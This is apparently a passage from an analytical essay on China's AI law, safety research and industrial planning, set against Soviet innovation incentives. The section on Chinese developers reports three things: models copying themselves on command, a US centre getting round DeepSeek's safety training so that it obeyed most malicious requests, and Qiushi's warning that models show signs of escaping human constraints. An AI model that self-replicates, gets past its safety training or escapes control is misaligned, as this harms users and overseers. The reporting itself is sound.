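IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported the July promise, and 新京报's *《国家信息化“十五五”规划》印发* (2026) reported the October one. In November, Wang Ruomeng of the planning commission spoke of a "basic, comprehensive" law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which noted that China still had no national AI law. He also promised safety standards and ethical rules covering an AI system's whole life cycle. 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀* (2026) reports that companies would get transition periods and "sandboxes" for testing products under looser rules, and would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

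Officials promised four times in eight months to go faster. When Wang spoke, the legislature's standing committee was in the middle of a five-day session. Xinhua had published the proposed agenda, which included bills on Antarctica, water, finance and cross-border corruption but no AI law. The only AI item was the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body that China promotes. The State Council wanted the legislature to ratify this agreement, which reached lawmakers before a domestic AI law did.

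Zhi has good reasons for wanting to delay a general law. He thinks China should regulate one field at a time and write a unified law once officials understand the technology and its uses better, because a general law written too early risks being a collection of vague principles. The rules on generative AI partly support his view, since they came fast and applied to real companies. But this approach has left the most serious risks until last, because no single industry or existing product is responsible for them.

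His priorities for the next three to five years do not suggest that the general law will be mainly about such risks either. He wants to make it easier for companies to use data, strengthen registration and assessment, settle who is liable for harm, and promote China's ideas on global governance. He wants innovation to come first. He is one scholar, and the government's draft may differ.

### What Chinese developers publish

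Some Chinese research on dangerous capabilities is public and specific. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai connected two openly available models to software that let them act on a computer, then told them to copy themselves. Alibaba's model produced a separate working copy in nine of ten attempts, and Meta's in five. The experiment showed that the models could copy themselves when told to, but it did not test whether they would try without being told.

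In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published the results of tests in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. It sorted models by risk into green, yellow and red zones and found none in the red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuading and manipulating people, and the institute could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. The registration system does not include tests of this kind.

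The companies that make the leading models have published less. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks, but it had not done so by the February 2025 deadline. DeepSeek included a safety section in its peer-reviewed paper on R1, which Nature published in September 2025. DeepSeek rated R1 without filters as moderately safe, about level with an OpenAI model from May 2024, and as much safer with the filters it uses in its own service.

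That difference matters because DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them gets the model without the filters. The same month, a US government testing centre used a common trick to get round the safety training of DeepSeek's most secure model, which then complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The centre belongs to a rival government, but the gap is wide, and the centre used the same method on both countries' models.

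These results are more than a year old, and companies may run tests they do not publish. The newer evidence is about what they advertise. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, Zhou Li (2026) celebrates three open-weight models: Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. He lists among GLM-5.3's achievements a score of 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of how well models find software vulnerabilities, which put it ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

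A safety team would treat the world's best score on a hacking test as a reason for caution before release. Zhou presents it as a victory for Chinese industry, and Zhipu let anyone download the model, so nobody can withdraw it now. But defenders need to find vulnerabilities too. Wang said in November that a Chinese model had recently helped deal with a sudden international security incident (新浪财经, 2026), though he did not name the incident or the model.

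Chinese laboratories are also pursuing the self-improvement that the cybersecurity committee wants people to watch. The LessWrong forum post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Chinese companies now seem to jacquesthibs to take general AI seriously, but not yet AI far beyond human ability.

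### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November 2026 the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") under the byline Qing Yuan, with no affiliation. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

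According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who described the 2017 plan as a cue to local officials, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The Chinese wording is slightly less definite, and some readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

The warning was probably deliberate. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, the journal's website had published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?", 2026), a commentary by Zhong Yan explaining why a powerful system could do great damage while pursuing a harmless goal. Zhong also reported AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of losing control completely, and the doubts of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. On 27 November the website published a shorter version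 of Qing Yuan's essay, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), and kept the passage on human survival.

Qing Yuan's remedies are much milder than the warning. The essay calls for better detection of risks, red lines, and keeping AI under human control at all times, but it does not define the red lines or call for slower development. It recommends that countries build trust by starting with "low-sensitivity" cooperation on climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. This is a slow way to prevent a catastrophe that Qing Yuan thinks is already looming, but the essay argues that distrust between the great powers has blocked cooperation on harder subjects such as military AI and joint risk assessment.

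Much of the essay is also about foreign policy. Qing Yuan criticises "individual countries" for repeated export controls and exclusive clubs, plainly meaning the United States, and argues for sharing power more widely by citing World Bank figures that a few developed countries hold 87 percent of large AI models. A year earlier, Chinese state media had made China look strong by crediting it with 40 percent of the world's large models. Because Beijing calls China a developing country, the two figures cannot both be right for the same list of models.

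### Sincere, diplomatic or about control

The best argument that officials are sincere is that they say these things to each other. Qiushi is written in Chinese for Party members. The Framework's warning about self-improving AI would also do little to justify censorship, and Chinese leaders have an obvious interest in staying in control. Nicolas Miailhe, a French expert on AI governance, praised the latest Framework in 澎湃新闻's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026) for clearly naming loss of control and malicious use, while asking China to take it further. He was a guest at a forum in China, so he may have been speaking partly out of politeness. Wang Zhiwei's admission that basic tests were missing is more convincing, because it reflected poorly on the government.

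The argument that the pledges serve diplomacy rests on their timing and audience. In 2026 China founded the cooperation organization, which has 38 founding members, and Zhong Yan used the OpenAI incident to argue that the American approach neglected safety. Xi and President Trump agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, and Trump said after they met in November that they would set up "joint guardrails". Language about shared danger helps China look responsible and argue against export controls. However, a government can use a risk for diplomacy and still believe the risk is real, as American and Soviet leaders did with nuclear war.

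Beijing's commitment to political control is the easiest to prove, because the state has enforced those rules. Companies have to test their chatbots for politically forbidden answers before launch, and Chongqing's only binding AI indicators are also about content. This shows that Beijing can impose burdensome requirements on AI companies when it cares enough. It has not yet done so to address the risk of humans losing control of AI.

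The State Council discussed both AI safety and computing power at its meeting on 29 June 2026. Xinhua reported that the ministers wanted to hold the "bottom line" of safety, improve testing and certification, and supervise AI according to its level of risk. They also called for faster construction of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which the five-year plan in March had only promised to study. The call for clusters is more specific than the safety promises, and it weakens the view that Beijing only wants to spread existing AI.

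The Soviet government signed the ban on biological weapons while secretly expanding its own programme, so a pledge that nobody can check deserves little weight. There is no comparable evidence that China is acting in bad faith on AI, and most of its pledges are not treaty obligations anyway. Outsiders can still look for changes that would require China to give something up.

| Area | What would show a real change | Position in early December 2026 |
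|---|---|---|
| Budgets | A published sum for research on controlling advanced AI | The State Council's June meeting and the planning commission's November statement came without one |
| Rules | Compulsory tests for hacking, weapons and loss of control, with power to stop a release | Voluntary guidance; the law is still in preparation |
| Releases | A company delays a model, or withholds its weights, because of such a test | Three leading developers released open weights in the months before the Qiushi essay |
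| Incidents | A public account of a Chinese model escaping its limits | The planning commission wants companies to disclose incidents |

Caixin reported in October that a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan had begun to invest. A safety programme even 1 percent as large would have 600 million yuan, enough to pay for a serious testing institute.

Model releases will probably be the first of these tests. The Qiushi essay was less than three weeks old in early December, so last summer's models came out too early to show its effect. Officials could privately ask developers to hold back a model, and outsiders would see only an unexplained delay. But if the next Chinese model with a record score on a hacking test is released with open weights and no published assessment of the danger, the warning about human survival will not yet have influenced the people who decide on releases.

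## Why similar plans produced different results in the two countries

Both governments published ambitious technology plans, but the people who had to act on them had different incentives. A Soviet factory director did well if his factory met its quota, while the people who decide whether to release a Chinese AI model mostly work for companies and do well if customers use it.

### Why Soviet managers avoided innovation

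The best-known explanation is in the economist Joseph Berliner's 1976 book, *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry*. According to Michael Kaser's review, Berliner did not expect to do fieldwork in Soviet factories, so he read almost everything Moscow published on the subject in the decade after 1965. He studied factories' decisions more than planners' decisions, and looked at prices, incentives, decision rules and the organisation of industry.

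Schroeder (1989), drawing on Berliner, argues in *The Implementation and Integration of Innovations in Soviet-Type Economies* that incentives were perhaps the greatest obstacle to innovation inside the factory. A manager who fell slightly short of the output target lost heavily, one who met it earned a sizeable bonus, and one who beat it got only a little more. Installing new machinery and learning to use it stopped production, which put the bonus at risk. The special bonuses for innovation were too small to make up for that risk.

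Soviet pricing also discouraged innovation. Officials often set a product's price when it was new and expensive to make, then left it unchanged as mass production cut the costs, so old products could be the most profitable. A manager under pressure to innovate could change an old product slightly, call it new and charge more, and customers bought it because they had little choice. Researchers did not help managers innovate, because the ministry typically chose a factory to make a design only after the researchers had finished it.

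Soviet managers also risked little by failing to innovate, because their firms had no competitors. Berliner used the term "invisible foot", a play on Adam Smith's invisible hand, for the harm that competition does to firms that don't innovate. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, said in 1971 that Soviet firms shied away from innovation "as the Devil shies away from incense".

Berliner relied on what Soviet officials and commentators were willing to print, so he may have missed causes they could not mention. He also thought that restrictions on cross-border travel, which are unrelated to bonuses, were perhaps the main reason the Soviet Union was not a leader in high technology. But unlike the travel restrictions, the bonus rules can explain why factories ignored Soviet inventions as well as foreign ones.

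### The ratchet

A manager who did well one year could also lose money the next. Planners did not know how much a factory could make, so they usually set the next target a little above the latest output. Economists call this the ratchet, after the tool that turns only one way. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls it "an almost universal feature of economic planning".

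Suppose a tractor factory has a quota of 100 tractors a year and could make 110 with a better process. The manager earns 30,000 roubles for meeting the quota, 500 more for each extra tractor, and nothing if he misses it. Each year's quota is last year's output plus three.

| Year | Quota if he shows everything | Output | Bonus (roubles) | Quota if he hides capacity | Output | Bonus (roubles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
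| 1 | 100 | 110 | 35,000 | 100 | 100 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 113 | 110 | 0 | 103 | 103 | 30,000 |
| 3 | 113 | 110 | 0 | 106 | 106 | 30,000 |
| 4 | 113 | 110 | 0 | 109 | 109 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 113 | 110 | 0 | 112 | 110 | 0 |
| Total | | 550 | 35,000 | | 528 | 120,000 |

The manager who hides what the factory can do earns more than three times as much as the honest one, and the country gets 22 fewer tractors. The honest manager also has a reason to do very badly in the second year, because he will miss the quota anyway and a bad result will lead to an easier quota.

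Soviet planners understood the problem and tried to fix part of it in 1971. Weitzman's *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976) describes a scheme that let managers choose their own targets and rewarded them most for choosing accurate ones. A manager earned a set amount for each unit he promised, earned less for each unit he made beyond his promise, and lost more than the set amount for each unit he fell short. Suppose these rates are 10, 7 and 13 roubles, and a manager expects to make ten extra tractors. If he promises ten and makes ten, he gets 100 roubles. If he promises none and makes ten, he gets 70. If he promises 20 and makes ten, he also gets 70 (200 − 130).

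Weitzman thought the scheme was clever but saw that it left the ratchet in place, because planners could still base the next targets on a good year. Fixing the scheme's rates for five years only delayed the penalty. Harrison (2006), in *Five-Year Plan*, judges the planning reforms of the 1960s and 1970s almost entirely fruitless, because producers did not trust planners with information that could be used to make them work harder.

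David Granick doubted that the ratchet existed, arguing from statistics in 1980 that Soviet planners did not raise targets in response to good results. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* disputes this with a different reading of his Soviet sources and with East German data, which show officials adjusting targets partly in response to performance. Officials lowered targets as well as raising them, so real quotas were probably less rigid than in the tractor example.

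### How far the five-year plans were fulfilled

Eugène Zaleski compared Soviet targets with results from 1928 to 1952 and concluded that the economy was not really planned. *Soviet Planning Archives* (Markevich and Gregory, 2003) summarises his finding that officials adopted a plan and then moved resources around case by case. Zaleski called the long-term plans "visions of growth". Factories worked to yearly, quarterly and monthly plans, which drifted away from the five-year targets.

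The first Soviet five-year plan, adopted in 1929, called for national income to double, investment to triple and consumption per person to rise by two-thirds. The study *Overambitious First Soviet Five-Year Plan* finds that these targets could not all be met together. Investment doubled, which Harrison counts as a great success for rapid industrialisation. But consumption collapsed, and by the end of 1932 the country was in a catastrophic famine.

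Later plans look much more successful in the official totals. Official industrial output missed its annual target in only four of the twenty years from 1960 to 1979. The CIA's *Comparing Planned and Actual Growth of Industrial Output in Centrally Planned Economies* (1980) also checked nine key products over the same years and found that they missed their targets more than 46 percent of the time. In 1977 official output grew by 5.7 percent, just above the planned 5.6, although more than two-thirds of the products with published figures missed their targets.

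The CIA explained that Soviet planners set targets mainly in physical quantities, but statisticians measured results in roubles, so they counted the padded prices of "new" products as growth. Harrison adds that planners learned to set targets producers could meet, and let producers negotiate lower ones during the plan. By the 1970s, a fulfilled plan was weak evidence that industry had done well.

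### Losses that somebody else pays

The Hungarian economist János Kornai attributed persistent shortages to the soft budget constraint, which a firm has when it expects somebody else to cover its losses. Soviet law allowed bankruptcy, but according to Schroeder a firm could lose money for years without risking it, because banks and officials would settle or cancel its debts.

In an appreciation excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021), the economist Gérard Roland describes how firms that could not go broke hardly cared what things cost. They asked for more and more materials, which caused shortages across the economy, and the shortages gave firms a reason to hoard. This helps explain the missing parts that delayed the Ryad computers, though Soviet factories were also bad at making chips.

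*Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) extends the idea beyond socialism to market economies and to countries moving from one system to the other. Any government that is unwilling to let a large employer or bank fail has the same problem, and China's has it on a large scale.

### How a Chinese plan works through firms it never named

| | Soviet factory | Private Chinese technology company |
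|---|---|---|
| What managers gain from | Meeting the output plan | Sales, profits and the value of their shares |
| Prices | The state set them | Mostly the market sets them |
| An outdated product | Officials allocated it to customers anyway | Customers buy from a rival |
| A missing part | The manager petitioned a ministry or used informal contacts | The company buys it, abroad if foreign governments allow |
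| Years of losses | The state paid | Investors give up, unless a city or state bank steps in |

Most targets in a Chinese plan do not bind private companies. No ministry cuts managers' pay when the country misses a localisation target, so managers have no reason to hide capacity from planners. Managers read the plan for hints about where subsidies, loans and customers will be. A company can take the hint, ignore it, or enter an industry that planners did not anticipate.

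Local governments also carry out much of China's plans by competing for factories, as they did for AI companies after the 2017 plan. In 2020 the inland city of Hefei and other state investors put 7 billion yuan into NIO, an electric carmaker that was running out of cash. NIO survived and set up its Chinese headquarters in Hefei. Wuhan backed Hongxin, a chipmaker founded in 2017 with plans to spend 128 billion yuan. It collapsed about three years later, and a district government took it over.

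Hefei used a more recent tool of Chinese policy, state purchases of company shares. In a government guidance fund, officials put in part of the money, raise the rest from banks, state companies and private investors, and take stakes in promising firms. A Soviet ministry had to choose a factory and tell it what to build, while a fund can back several rivals and keep its shares in the winner, provided that officials let the losers close.

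Chinese companies could also buy what they lacked, and they sold to customers who could refuse their products. Soviet planners used imports to supplement domestic production, so Soviet factories did not have to compete with foreign goods. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and foreign firms brought machines, methods and experienced managers. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, companies based in China accounted for nearly a quarter of the growth in world exports related to the ten Made in China 2025 sectors from 2015 to 2023. Some of that growth came from foreign-owned companies, including firms that moved production to China and make many of the machine tools it exports.

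All this makes a Chinese plan much easier to fulfil than a Soviet one. Planners who name an industry but not the companies succeed if any company does, as DeepSeek did, though no ministry had picked it. This also makes planners look more effective than they are, because they can count the winners as results of the plan and blame the losers' managers.

### The cost of many bets

The same competition leads companies to build far too many factories. China's capacity to make older types of chips grew more than four times as fast as world demand between 2015 and 2023, according to the Commission. The Taiwanese chipmaker Powerchip is moving into AI-related products to avoid Chinese competitors. In 2024, revenue at Chinese makers of computer-controlled machine tools fell 5.2 percent and profits fell 76.6 percent, partly because the companies compete on price.

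Soft budgets led to shortages in the Soviet Union but to gluts in China. The probable reason is that Soviet firms competed for materials at fixed prices and could sell whatever they made, while Chinese firms can buy materials freely but have to compete for customers. In China, cheap loans and subsidies therefore lead to extra capacity and falling prices. Gluts are easier to live with than shortages because buyers get cheap cars and solar panels, but banks, taxpayers and competitors still bear the losses.

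Some of the surplus goes abroad. Boullenois and colleagues reported in May 2026 that China's trade surplus in manufactured goods had roughly doubled since 2019, to about 2 trillion dollars. They found that Beijing acknowledged the problem but kept supporting crowded industries and urged them to upgrade rather than cut capacity. The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members compete with Chinese firms, paid for the study, but falling profits at Chinese firms are consistent with its findings.

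### Lind, Ding and Naughton

The American political scientist Jennifer Lind argues in *Autocracy 2.0* (2025) that China's rulers have learned to permit innovation without giving up power, an approach she calls "smart authoritarianism". Older dictatorships controlled society so tightly that they stifled their economies. China's leaders kept their censors and police, but they also opened universities, welcomed foreign business and let entrepreneurs get rich. The comparison with the Soviet Union supports her argument, because Soviet engineers lacked nearly all of these freedoms and China's best AI companies depend on them.

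Lind's argument depends on the rulers holding back when control becomes expensive, and they do not always do so. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them. In 2021 the government banned most profit-making tutoring in school subjects, destroying much of the industry. Officials later became friendlier to private business. Lind can count this as learning, but it could also be a temporary retreat, and a few years are not enough to tell.

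Jeffrey Ding thinks China's ability to spread new technology widely matters more than its ability to invent it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies three industrial revolutions and finds that the countries that gained most were the best at spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through the whole economy, and that inventing it first mattered less. He sees diffusion as China's weak point because its top laboratories and companies are far ahead of its ordinary firms. He has made the same point about the postwar Soviet Union, whose scientific achievements led foreigners to overestimate it.

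Ding would expect the low use of large models in Chinese factories. But China does not seem slow to adopt technology in general. Its yearly installations of industrial robots tripled between 2015 and 2024, and electric cars spread faster there than in most rich countries. Ding's case is strongest for technologies that require firms to reorganise. A robot arm can replace a welder without much change elsewhere, but AI that plans production needs good data and trained staff. AI Plus suggests that Beijing shares his diagnosis, though officials can count subsidised purchases more easily than they can create those skills.

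The economist Barry Naughton points out in *The Rise of China's Industrial Policy* (2021) that China grew extremely fast for almost thirty years after 1978 without much of an industrial policy. The government began to intervene seriously only around 2006, and greatly expanded its intervention in the following decade under Xi. The plans therefore cannot explain China's rise, and nobody yet knows whether they have been worth their cost.

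Events since his book fit his concerns about cost and central control. Boullenois and colleagues describe Beijing taking tighter control of public spending, bank loans and share markets, merging guidance funds, and cutting local subsidies that it considers wasteful. They report weaker private investment and slower growth of research spending in important industries. Tighter control could prevent failures like Hongxin but also successes like NIO, since a single national fund has fewer chances to be right than dozens of cities do.

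Naughton and Lind disagree mainly about whether the Chinese state will loosen its control when growth suffers. Lind's history gives reasons to expect that it will, but the leadership's present confidence gives none. Boullenois and colleagues find that Chinese policymakers believe their model is superior and are extending it to more industries.

### Where the Soviet analogy holds

China has escaped the worst Soviet problems. Its customers can refuse bad products, its firms face rivals, and its researchers often work for the company that will sell the result. A private manager can introduce a new process without asking a ministry or losing a bonus. These differences make the Soviet computer record a poor reason to expect China to fail at AI.

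Chinese statistics are closer to the Soviet kind. Soviet managers relabelled old machines as new, and Chinese statisticians count sales of AI phones towards the AI industry. China's planners have also adopted the late Soviet habit of setting targets below the trend, as in their 2030 target for core digital industries. According to Harrison's *Gosplan* (2004), Stalin tried to keep his planners honest by not judging them on whether the country fulfilled the plan, because every minister he judged that way had a reason to mislead him. In China, however, the department that drafts the five-year plan also does the detailed work of evaluating it.

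Both systems have also rewarded people for raising measured output, whether or not it was useful. Chinese cities paid for worthless patent applications, much as Soviet ministries paid for computers nobody wanted. The damage is usually smaller in China because Chinese companies still have to sell products. The damage there is probably greatest where the state is the main customer, as with many local computing centres and public contracts for AI models.

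Chinese officials have become more guarded since they took down the Made in China 2025 documents, but China remains far less secretive than the Soviet Union was. Chinese AI companies still publish papers and models that anyone can download, whereas Soviet officials restricted access even to the Comprehensive Programme.

American export rules have brought back a Soviet problem that China had solved through trade. A Chinese developer that cannot buy or rent the best foreign chips has to wait for domestic factories, as Soviet computer designers did. It is still better off than they were because several Chinese chipmakers want its business and it can use chips bought earlier.

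### A frontier that moves within months

Earlier technologies changed slowly enough for a plan to catch up. IBM's System/360 was still worth copying when the first Ryads appeared eight years later. If a new leading AI model appears every six months, there will be ten generations during a five-year plan, and a ministry that picks a technical approach at the start will probably be funding an outdated one by the end. The Soviet method, in which officials chose the technology and then allocated the materials, would work even worse for AI models than it did for computers.

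Catching up is faster with AI models than with computers, as long as the developer has enough chips. DeepSeek followed OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, without building a factory. Much of the knowledge is in published papers and downloadable models, and engineers take the rest with them when they change companies. An independent company can also drop a failed approach in a week, which is harder for a ministry programme with contracts, budgets and reputations tied to it.

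Chips, power stations and data centres take years to build, however, and a five-year plan can help with those. China's planners can therefore influence how much computing power the country has in 2030 more than which models will run on it. Adoption is slow too, because a factory needs time to collect data and retrain its staff no matter how quickly the models improve. If a company took three years to install an AI system, the model in it could be six generations old by the end, and the company would benefit from newer models only if the system had been designed to let it replace the old one.
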